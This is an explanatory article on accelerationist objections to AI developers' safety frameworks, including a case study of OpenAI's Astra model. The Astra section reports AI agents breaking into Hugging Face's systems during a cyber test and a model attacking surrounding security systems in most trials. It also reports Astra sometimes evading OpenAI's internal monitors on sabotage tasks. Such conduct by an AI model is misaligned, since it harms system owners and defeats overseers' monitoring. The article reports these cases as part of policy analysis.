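# Accelerationist and Techno-Optimist Objections to AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

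## Who objects to AI developers' safety frameworks, and what do they object to?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which model abilities it would treat as dangerous and which protections it will put in place before releasing a model that has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated) by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities and that proposed the idea of such policies.

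Some of the people most worried about AI think companies' own safety promises are far too weak. Accelerationists, venture capitalists and advocates of openly released models think the frameworks are too cautious. They argue that the frameworks guard against dangers nobody has demonstrated, and that this caution harms the public by slowing progress and concentrating power in a few large companies.

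### An if-then promise

The core of most frameworks is a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example that if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get such help from it. The ability that triggers the promise is a capability threshold, and the protection the promise requires is a safeguard.

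The primer's fuller version of the safeguard has two parts. Even a determined user must be unable to get the advice out of the model with any "jailbreak" (a pattern of prompts that gets round a model's restrictions). Terrorists must also be very unlikely to get hold of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot ensure both should not release the model, and probably has to pause development as the threshold comes near. A developer whose models fall well short of the threshold has little to do except keep testing.

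Developers could therefore adopt the scheme before they had a dangerous model, and in 2023 they did not think they had one. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. When it announced its policy, it placed Claude on the second level, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but whose answers are not useful because they are too unreliable or too close to what a search engine would find. It reserved the third level for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

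METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, explained the reasoning behind such policies. People who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could both accept one because, if the tests worked, it would stop development only where a dangerous ability had appeared. METR also expected companies to learn which protections to build first, and it wanted the policies to serve as practice for later rules, including industry standards, outside audits and regulation. Anthropic added a commercial motive. It hoped that if its rivals adopted similar policies, they would all have to solve safety problems to keep competing, which it called a "race to the top".

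Governments took up the idea quickly. Britain promoted it in 2023 as "responsible capability scaling", and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the move and urged every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary promise to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. Ten months after the French summit, Mistral and Zhipu were still among the signatories with no framework listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents.

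### The critics and their interests

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, predates AI developers' safety frameworks. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022. A few days later, in a tweet preserved on Know Your Meme, he described it as a revolt of engineers against the would-be "gatekeepers and controllers" of AI.

Jezos and bayeslord set out the theory behind e/acc in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022). They start from the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up free energy, and they see life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly capable ways of doing so. They then borrow Fisher's theorem from population genetics, under which average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more across a population. They argue that regulators work from crude models and poor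 information and suppress variance to make their job manageable, so heavy regulation slows civilisation's adaptation.

The step from genes to companies is an analogy, and the notes contain little support for it. Fitness in Fisher's sense also means success at leaving offspring, which doesn't guarantee a good outcome for anyone. A reader made a similar point in a comment beneath the post, describing a doctor who leaves a patient's cancer untreated because her death is "the will of the universe". The argument is also hard to apply to safety frameworks because its target is control from above. A dozen companies each trying out their own rules look rather like the variance that Jezos and bayeslord want to protect, at least until the rules converge.

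In *The Automation Race*, a December 2023 newspaper column, Kevin Roose followed the movement from late-night group chats to a San Francisco nightclub, where hundreds of people danced at a party called "Keep AI Open". Forbes had just identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and was running Extropic, an AI hardware start-up.

By that time, venture capitalists had joined the objectors. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had added "e/acc" to his online profile and named Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his techno-optimist manifesto. His firm has invested in both OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, and Mistral, which releases many of its models openly. David Sacks, a partner at Craft Ventures, brought the investors' outlook into government as the White House's "AI czar". He left that post in March 2026 to co-chair the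 president's council of advisers on science and technology, according to Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*.

Advocates of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, object more specifically to safeguards that depend on keeping weights secret, because these rule out open release. They include Jeremy Howard, Yann LeCun and Hugging Face. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free, and later Answer.AI, a research company that builds on open models. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta while it gave away the weights of its Llama models, and has since left to start his own company. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models and sells hosting and computing to its users.

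A fourth group is the nationalist "tech right". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, distinguishes it from e/acc by its aim of American dominance and lists Sacks and Andreessen among its leading figures. Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates and campaigns against those who want regulation.

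The guide also names Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a leading opponent of the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others had called for that month. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports about his private life raised national security questions, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, as NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026) reported. Few firms would lose more from a general slowdown than Nvidia, which dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models. Huang has lobbied successfully for permission to sell some of these chips to China. Nvidia has also invested in many of its customers, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

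These people agree on less than their common label suggests. The founders of e/acc profess no loyalty to any country or even to the human species, declaring "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The tech right, by contrast, wants America to win the AI race. People in China can download an open-weight model as easily as Americans can, which suits Howard's cause better than a nationalist's.

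Critics also dismiss the danger for incompatible reasons. LeCun, while still at Meta, compared the debate over existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920" (quoted in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*), since in his view the technology in question does not exist yet. Verdon looks forward to minds greater than ours and puts the chance that they destroy humanity at "zero or near zero" (quoted in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*). On LeCun's view, a threshold for superhuman abilities is premature but does little harm, because no model will cross it for a long time, while on Verdon's it would block the greater minds he hopes for.

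The frameworks' defenders have interests too. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models whose weights they keep private, so a norm of guarding weights burdens them far less than it would a company that gives its weights away. The defenders also belong to a small, connected group. METR thanked the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky for helping to frame the original idea, and he now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the concern about AI catastrophe comes, as a thin veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

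The dispute does not split companies neatly into two camps. Nvidia and Meta have both published safety frameworks, and so has OpenAI, whose president helps fund the campaign against regulation.

### The objections, and what they are usually aimed at

The critics' case comes down to six objections.

- The dangers behind the thresholds are speculative, and nobody has shown that a model can cause harm on the scale the frameworks describe.
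- Testing, safeguards and pauses hold back a technology whose benefits in medicine, science and living standards far outweigh its risks.
- A developer cannot guard weights that it has given away, so a framework that demands guarded weights amounts to a ban on open release for the most capable models.
- Large companies can afford elaborate safety procedures and small ones cannot, so the frameworks protect the companies that wrote them.
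- Chinese developers will not wait while American ones restrain themselves.
- Voluntary policies get officials and the public used to the idea that a model needs clearance, and so prepare the way for government licensing.

Few of the critics' best-known texts quote a safety framework, and several were published before any existed. The e/acc notes came out more than a year before the first framework, and Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World" came out three months before it, in June 2023. Andreessen was criticizing fear of AI in general, as were LeCun in his turbojet remark and the e/acc founders when they debated AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen. The notes for that episode include the line that "doomerism" has an "unpriced opportunity cost".

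Much of the remaining criticism concerns legislation. Leading the Future spends its money on elections, and Huang calls for light regulation. Howard's July 2023 essay, "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment", opposed proposals to license and monitor the development of powerful models.

A few complaints come closer to the companies' own policies. Sacks has accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulation that suits it, though he was objecting more to the company's politics than to any specific part of its policy. Songyee Yoon, an investor in AI companies, said in Marketplace's *For some "AI accelerationists," the goal is superhuman intelligence ASAP* (2025) that accelerationists regard anything that slows adoption as a roadblock. That would include a framework that delays a release.

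Some of the closest early scrutiny of METR's proposal came from the accelerationists' opponents, who worried that it would seem to offer company policies as a good substitute for regulation or a global pause. METR reworded a passage in response a month after publishing the proposal. It had also raised two of the accelerationists' points itself, that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead and that poor tests might repeatedly raise false alarms.

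An argument against a law does not automatically count against a company's policy. The complaint that regulators know too little about a fast-moving technology is much weaker against a developer that tests its own model. The complaint that the bioweapons danger is imaginary applies to a bioweapons threshold no matter who wrote it, and the complaint about China applies to any restraint that Chinese developers do not share. The licensing objection is a prediction that one kind of rule will turn into another, so judging it requires distinguishing between the two.

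### A policy, a legal duty and a permit

As company policy, the weapons threshold from the Carnegie example binds the developer only for as long as the developer chooses. Anthropic's board approved the Responsible Scaling Policy and can change it after consulting a trust that the company set up to watch over its public mission. Anthropic said at the outset that it expected to revise the policy often. A customer or rival who thinks the threshold is too high or too low can only complain.

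California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write and publish such a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Each company still decides where to set the weapons threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more prescriptive about the framework's form. Companies that sign it commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

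Under government approval, by contrast, an official decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate, and the developer may not release the model until the official agrees. This is licensing if a statute establishes it, and de facto licensing if the government gets the same result through informal requests or through powers it holds for other purposes.

Anthropic's first announcement blurred the categories by comparing the company's policy to the safety testing that carmakers and aircraft makers do before selling a product. In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, while aircraft makers need the Federal Aviation Administration to approve their designs. In 2023 there was no federal standard for catastrophic AI risk, so Anthropic was promising to meet a standard it had written itself.

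METR also left open what form regulation should eventually take. It hoped for rules that would require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and to accept restrictions where nothing else would contain the risk. A legislature could do this by requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it, or by requiring a permit for every release, which is what accelerationists expect.

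## What do the frameworks actually require?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks contain commitments that the companies chose to make, while separate documents cover what the law now requires. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, but kept its older Preparedness Framework as its own policy on the most serious risks. Anthropic also has a compliance document for California's statute.

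The companies' promises now differ a good deal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still requires the company to have safeguards in place for each dangerous ability before it goes further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) still lists dangerous abilities, but it has moved most of the strictest consequences into recommendations for the whole industry.

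### OpenAI's two levels of danger

OpenAI limits its framework to "severe harm", by which it means an event that kills or gravely injures people in their thousands, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to harm on that scale: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyber attacks, and speeding up AI research.

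OpenAI adds a danger to its list only if it meets five criteria, which are based partly on Meta's framework. The model must have a plausible causal path to the harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the threat must be severe. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, it must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. In 2025 OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the list because it did not fit these criteria. It also moved nuclear weapons to a separate list of research topics, since nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

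OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. A model is High if its abilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical if they could well open up "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". In biology, a High model gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. A Critical model lets an expert develop a new agent comparable to those that American health authorities rank as most dangerous, or operates laboratory equipment to make a biological threat with no human involved. In AI research, a High model helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. A Critical model fully automates the research. One sign would be a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

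OpenAI may sell a High model only if it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, such as refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring that catches malicious users, or access only for people it trusts. It must also secure the model during development. For a Critical model, OpenAI must start minimising the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. It also promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Development can then resume under those controls.

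To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. Its biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the release of the agent. A score above a preset level suggests, but does not prove, that the model has reached the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts. It then reviews a separate report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI promises outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

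OpenAI's earlier rule sounded firmer than its current one. The company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The current version drops the "low" and "medium" labels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its actual work. It also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards.

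### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, applied to the company no matter what anyone else did. Anthropic would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards for that model's safety level, so it would have to pause if the safeguards were late. The policy described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined, which Anthropic hoped to fill in when it knew more about such models.

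The October 2024 revision kept this promise but loosened some of the rules around it. "Safety level" now referred to a set of safeguards rather than a class of model. A model's ability to survive and spread without human help now triggered only further tests, where before it had triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic could also accumulate six months of improvements to a model, instead of three, before a full round of testing. That same month, Anthropic disclosed where it had broken its own rules. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it hadn't used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that none of the lapses posed more than a minimal risk to safety.

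In May 2025 Anthropic first put its third-level safeguards into effect. That month it also narrowed the level so that security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the bioweapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument about the threat is sensible, but Anthropic both made and accepted it in the month when it had to meet the standard.

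Anthropic counts the third level as a success. To comply, it developed better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, at a reasonable cost. It did not expect the higher levels to go as well, and it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic had trouble measuring the risk its models posed. They had begun to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for later levels looked impossible for one company to build. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had described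 security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could meet them easily, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

Since version 3, Anthropic's framework has listed, for each dangerous ability, what the company plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers stopped building AI, the least careful would set the pace.

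Anthropic's plans for itself are similar to its recommendations for all developers when the risk is a model that helps with known biological and chemical weapons. It promises to keep its third-level protections or better ones, and expects these to satisfy its recommendation. The plans and recommendations differ most for AI that could replace the company's entire research staff. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that not even a leading state could steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's chief executive could not get round the controls. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all its critical development work, test how its models behave, and publish the findings for outside review.

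Anthropic has reworded the threshold for automated research twice since February. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Because gains compound, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

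Anthropic has dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It now commits to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on how its competitors are doing, and says it would "strongly consider" a pause in others. It mostly offers disclosure instead. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report covering the dangers it has considered, the test results and the safeguards, and it will show the full text to at least 200 employees. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grade its own progress. Each Risk Report must explain whether Anthropic believes a model's benefits justify its risks, so accelerationists can no longer say that the policy leaves out the benefits.

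### The two texts compared

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attack; AI self-improvement |
| Wording of thresholds | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make known weapons; "functionally substitute" for scarce experts in making new ones; plausibly able to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier; replace all research staff or double the speed of AI progress | High: "significantly increase existing risk vectors". Critical: "a qualitatively new threat vector" |
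| What crossing one triggers | Weapons: present protections or stronger. Sabotage: analysis in Risk Reports. Automated research: security projects, logging, behavioural tests | High: safeguards before release and security during development. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the company's trust must also approve if the case leans on the risk from rivals' models | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group |
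| Who checks | Outside reviewers, if Anthropic heavily redacts a report on its most capable models or if the trust asks; a yearly outside review of procedure | A board committee; outside testers where OpenAI sees a need and can find them |
| Does it require a halt? | A delay, in two situations that depend on competitors | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber attack, so a model would not cross any line in it just by becoming extremely good at breaking into computers. Anthropic covers other kinds of misuse in a separate usage policy. At OpenAI, cyber attack was the first ability to reach the Critical level.

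### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only the goal.

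OpenAI described its evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that its training data had included the material. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

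Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of attacks that let a web page escape the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain it, and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, which is the first route to Critical. Its published examples are narrower, coming from a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. The framework allows this judgement because the company makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence together. A company could therefore apply the Critical label early out of caution or late because it is in a hurry.

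OpenAI's promise to halt is just as hard to check from outside. The company paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls and let other work continue. Strictly, the promise applied only once Astra had reached Critical, and in August OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached that level. But the company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising to "evolve" the framework, and two weeks later it classified Astra under the 2025 definition. OpenAI's August statements listed many new controls but did not say whether they met the Critical standard required to end a halt.

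By the time OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it had also concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. Some were meant to stop malicious users. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also added filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts to catch requests that the model failed to refuse.

Other safeguards addressed the risk that the model might attack something without being asked. OpenAI had reason to worry, because in July its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none.

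OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September. It reserved the strongest cyber features for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI conceded that its limits would block some legitimate efforts by agencies and businesses to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The automatic monitor can also interrupt harmless work unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time.

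OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes outside evaluations of the model's alignment by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The framework gives outside testers no veto, however. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra kept to its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor, because its written reasoning contained less incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway, relying more on the model's improved behaviour than on its own ability to catch bad behaviour.

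### What the frameworks leave alone

Astra's classification created duties only for OpenAI. Nothing in OpenAI's framework would have stopped a rival from releasing an equally capable model the same day without safeguards. Outside OpenAI, the classification affected the company's customers, including security firms that could not yet get the restricted features they wanted.

Neither company limits how much computing power anyone else may use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes computing thresholds because they determine which models are covered by the laws it addresses, but OpenAI's own policy does not depend on them.

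Anthropic does want rules for other companies. It recommends that outside bodies decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It accepts that national regulation might be the way to do this, and adds that such a system should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. The recommendation is company policy, so it doesn't bind anyone. Still, this passage gives the most support to the fear that voluntary frameworks prepare the way for licensing, because officials who judge whether safety arguments are adequate could easily end up deciding whether models may be released.

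Both companies can also rewrite their promises. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. It must publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. OpenAI has tightened its practice since the summer without relying on the 2025 text. In November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI adopted these rules without anyone's permission and could drop them the same way.

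## Why do critics think AI should be allowed by default?

Permissionless innovation is the doctrine that people may try out a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case against it, and that society should deal with any problems later. Most of the accelerationists' case against slowing AI rests on this doctrine. Its best-known advocate, Adam Thierer, was at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, when he published the revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). In it, he contrasts the doctrine with the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that society should curtail or forbid innovations until their developers prove them harmless.

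That is an extreme version. A milder one says only that society may restrict a possibly dangerous activity before anyone has proved the danger. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks are closer to the milder one. For instance, OpenAI doesn't have to show that a High model is harmless before releasing it.

### From the early internet to AI

Thierer's main example is the internet. In 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that sending e-mail for profit over the ARPAnet, the government network that grew into the internet, was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer thinks the people behind the ban meant well but could not imagine what businesses would do with an open network. The government opened the internet to commerce in the early 1990s, and online shops, search engines and social networks followed.

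The Clinton administration then made this openness official policy. In its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), the White House said the private sector must continue to lead and that the market would produce more innovation than a regulated industry would. Clinton also directed federal agencies to encourage industry to regulate itself (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

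The internet is good evidence that a ban can prevent far more good than anyone expects. It is weaker evidence that governments should generally not intervene, since the White House acknowledged that public money had helped pay for the network. Thierer also chose a technology that turned out well. Finding out how often early restrictions are a mistake would require looking at technologies that turned out badly too.

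Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was promoting these ideas before the argument over AI safety frameworks began. The firm featured Thierer and called the American internet perhaps the best example of his doctrine. Thierer has since moved to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. RealClearPolicy's *Regulation and the Case for Permissionless Innovation* (2025) describes a podcast in which he was still urging America to keep to the same model.

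Marc Andreessen goes further than Thierer, calling the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation" in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He expects AI to give every child a tutor and every scientist an assistant, and to speed up economic growth and the discovery of medicines. He therefore argues that companies should be allowed to build it as fast and aggressively as they can, a proposal Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he named the precautionary principle as an enemy, wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and called preventable deaths that result from holding AI back "a form of murder". His view has changed little. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), a conversation with the writer Michael Malice, he attributes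 many common fears to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity.

### The case for putting the burden on the restrictor

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can foresee all the benefits of a technology before people have tried it.
2. When a restriction prevents a benefit, nobody sees the loss, so officials tend to underestimate it.
3. When a technology does harm, people can usually correct the problem afterwards.
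4. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance should therefore have to show why.

The point about invisible losses comes from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who distinguished a policy's visible effects from its unseen ones. If a new drug kills a patient, the family knows whom to blame, but when a patient dies because a drug's development was delayed, the family may never know that the drug could have existed.

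Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, with the rest going to society. If the same is true of AI, a developer that delays a useful model loses only a small fraction of what the public loses.

Andreessen also argues that people have panicked over electric light, cars and radio, and he points readers to the Pessimists Archive, an online collection of such scares. In notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm and, if so, where in the archive those predictions appear. The question is fair because a collection of false alarms cannot show how common false alarms are. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have had bad results, and that a moral panic may contain a legitimate concern.

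Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, reach a similar conclusion from their claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy, an idea they take from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).

The physics gives these critics little support. A contributor to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong discussion, accepts that life might maximise entropy production on a planet, within certain constraints. On the scale of the universe, however, black holes produce so much more entropy that life's contribution is negligible. Anyone who used entropy production to decide what we should build would therefore have to prefer black holes to civilisations.

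The e/acc argument is also a poor basis for optimism about humans. Jezos and bayeslord predict that higher forms of intelligence will win out because they are better at finding and using resources. They also say nobody need worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones will outcompete them, but they offer no experiment or observation to support this. Even if both predictions are right, the winners might have no use for humans. Thierer's doctrine depends on people still being able to correct their mistakes, and the physics gives no reason to think they will be.

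### When correction comes too late

Thierer's faith that problems will be corrected rests largely on experience with consumer technology. People grow used to a new device, customers abandon a bad product, courts award damages and consumer agencies punish deception. This works only if someone notices the harm, traces it to its cause and stops it before the damage is too great to repair.

Many of AI's faults can be remedied after they cause harm. If a company's chatbot gives bad tax advice, the company can correct it and compensate the customer. But if someone used a model to engineer a disease, withdrawing the model would not stop the infection, and the company could not compensate thousands of dead people. A developer that has released a model's weights can't even withdraw the model.

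Thierer accepts that some dangers call for precaution. He notes that governments restrict possession of uranium and bazookas, and he would consider at least light precaution where a new technology threatens "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" harm. He calls this narrower rule an "anti-catastrophe principle".

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, similarly criticises the precautionary principle but accepts a version of it for catastrophes. Thierer quotes his warning that a measure against one catastrophe makes no sense if it creates another catastrophic risk. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Sunstein's position therefore supports taking catastrophic risks seriously but does not settle whether a pause would reduce them.

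Thierer's exception closely resembles OpenAI's criteria for including a danger in its Preparedness Framework, which also require the harm to be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The biggest difference is that OpenAI requires the danger only to be plausible, while Thierer lists "highly probable" in a table of the conditions under which precaution might make sense, though he omits it when he describes them in his text.

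OpenAI has the stronger argument here. People wear seat belts even though a crash on any given trip is very unlikely, because a belt takes little effort to wear and a crash can kill them. Requiring harm to be highly probable would rule out precautions like this, even against the worst disasters. But plausibility alone is an easy standard to meet, since a determined pessimist can describe a plausible path from almost any technology to disaster.

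In June 2023, Andreessen asked the people who feared AI what their testable hypothesis was and how they would know that a "danger zone" was near. Anthropic published its first framework three months later, and capability thresholds are an attempt to answer him. A threshold gives developers something to test for, such as whether a model helps a novice make a known weapon, rather than requiring them to prove that AI will never cause a catastrophe. Judging whether the tests measure real danger takes evidence about biology and cyber attacks.

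Precaution can also be hard to correct, and Andreessen gives a strong example. He blames the precautionary principle for the lack of large-scale civilian nuclear power, and notes that Richard Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000. A country can start building plants now, but it can't recover the decades of cleaner energy it has missed. A company's policy is easier to reverse than a nation's energy policy, as Anthropic's frequent revisions to its own policy show.

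### How much delay is worth it?

Thierer recommends weighing costs against benefits. Suppose, hypothetically, that delaying a model by three months would deprive society of 1 unit of benefit, and that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would do only 50 units of harm, the delay has to reduce the chance by more than 2 percentage points.

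To break even, a delay must reduce the probability of catastrophe by an amount equal to the cost of the delay divided by the cost of the catastrophe. If better safeguards would halve a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, they would reduce it by half a percentage point. If delay costs 4 units a year, it would be worth waiting up to 15 months for those safeguards when a catastrophe costs 1,000 units, but only about three weeks when it costs 50.

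The case for a delay depends on how much it reduces the danger. A developer that waits three months without improving its safeguards may achieve nothing, however dangerous its model is. The benefit also shrinks if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. An accelerationist can therefore take a danger seriously and still oppose a particular delay. But when Andreessen describes deaths from slowing AI as murder, he leaves out the deaths that a badly protected model might cause, which should count too.

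At the extreme, the trade-off is between enormous wealth and the risk of human extinction. In the economist Charles Jones's "The AI Dilemma" (2024), how much risk is acceptable depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people grow richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same idea in a model that measures this loss with a number, θ (theta). If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If θ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

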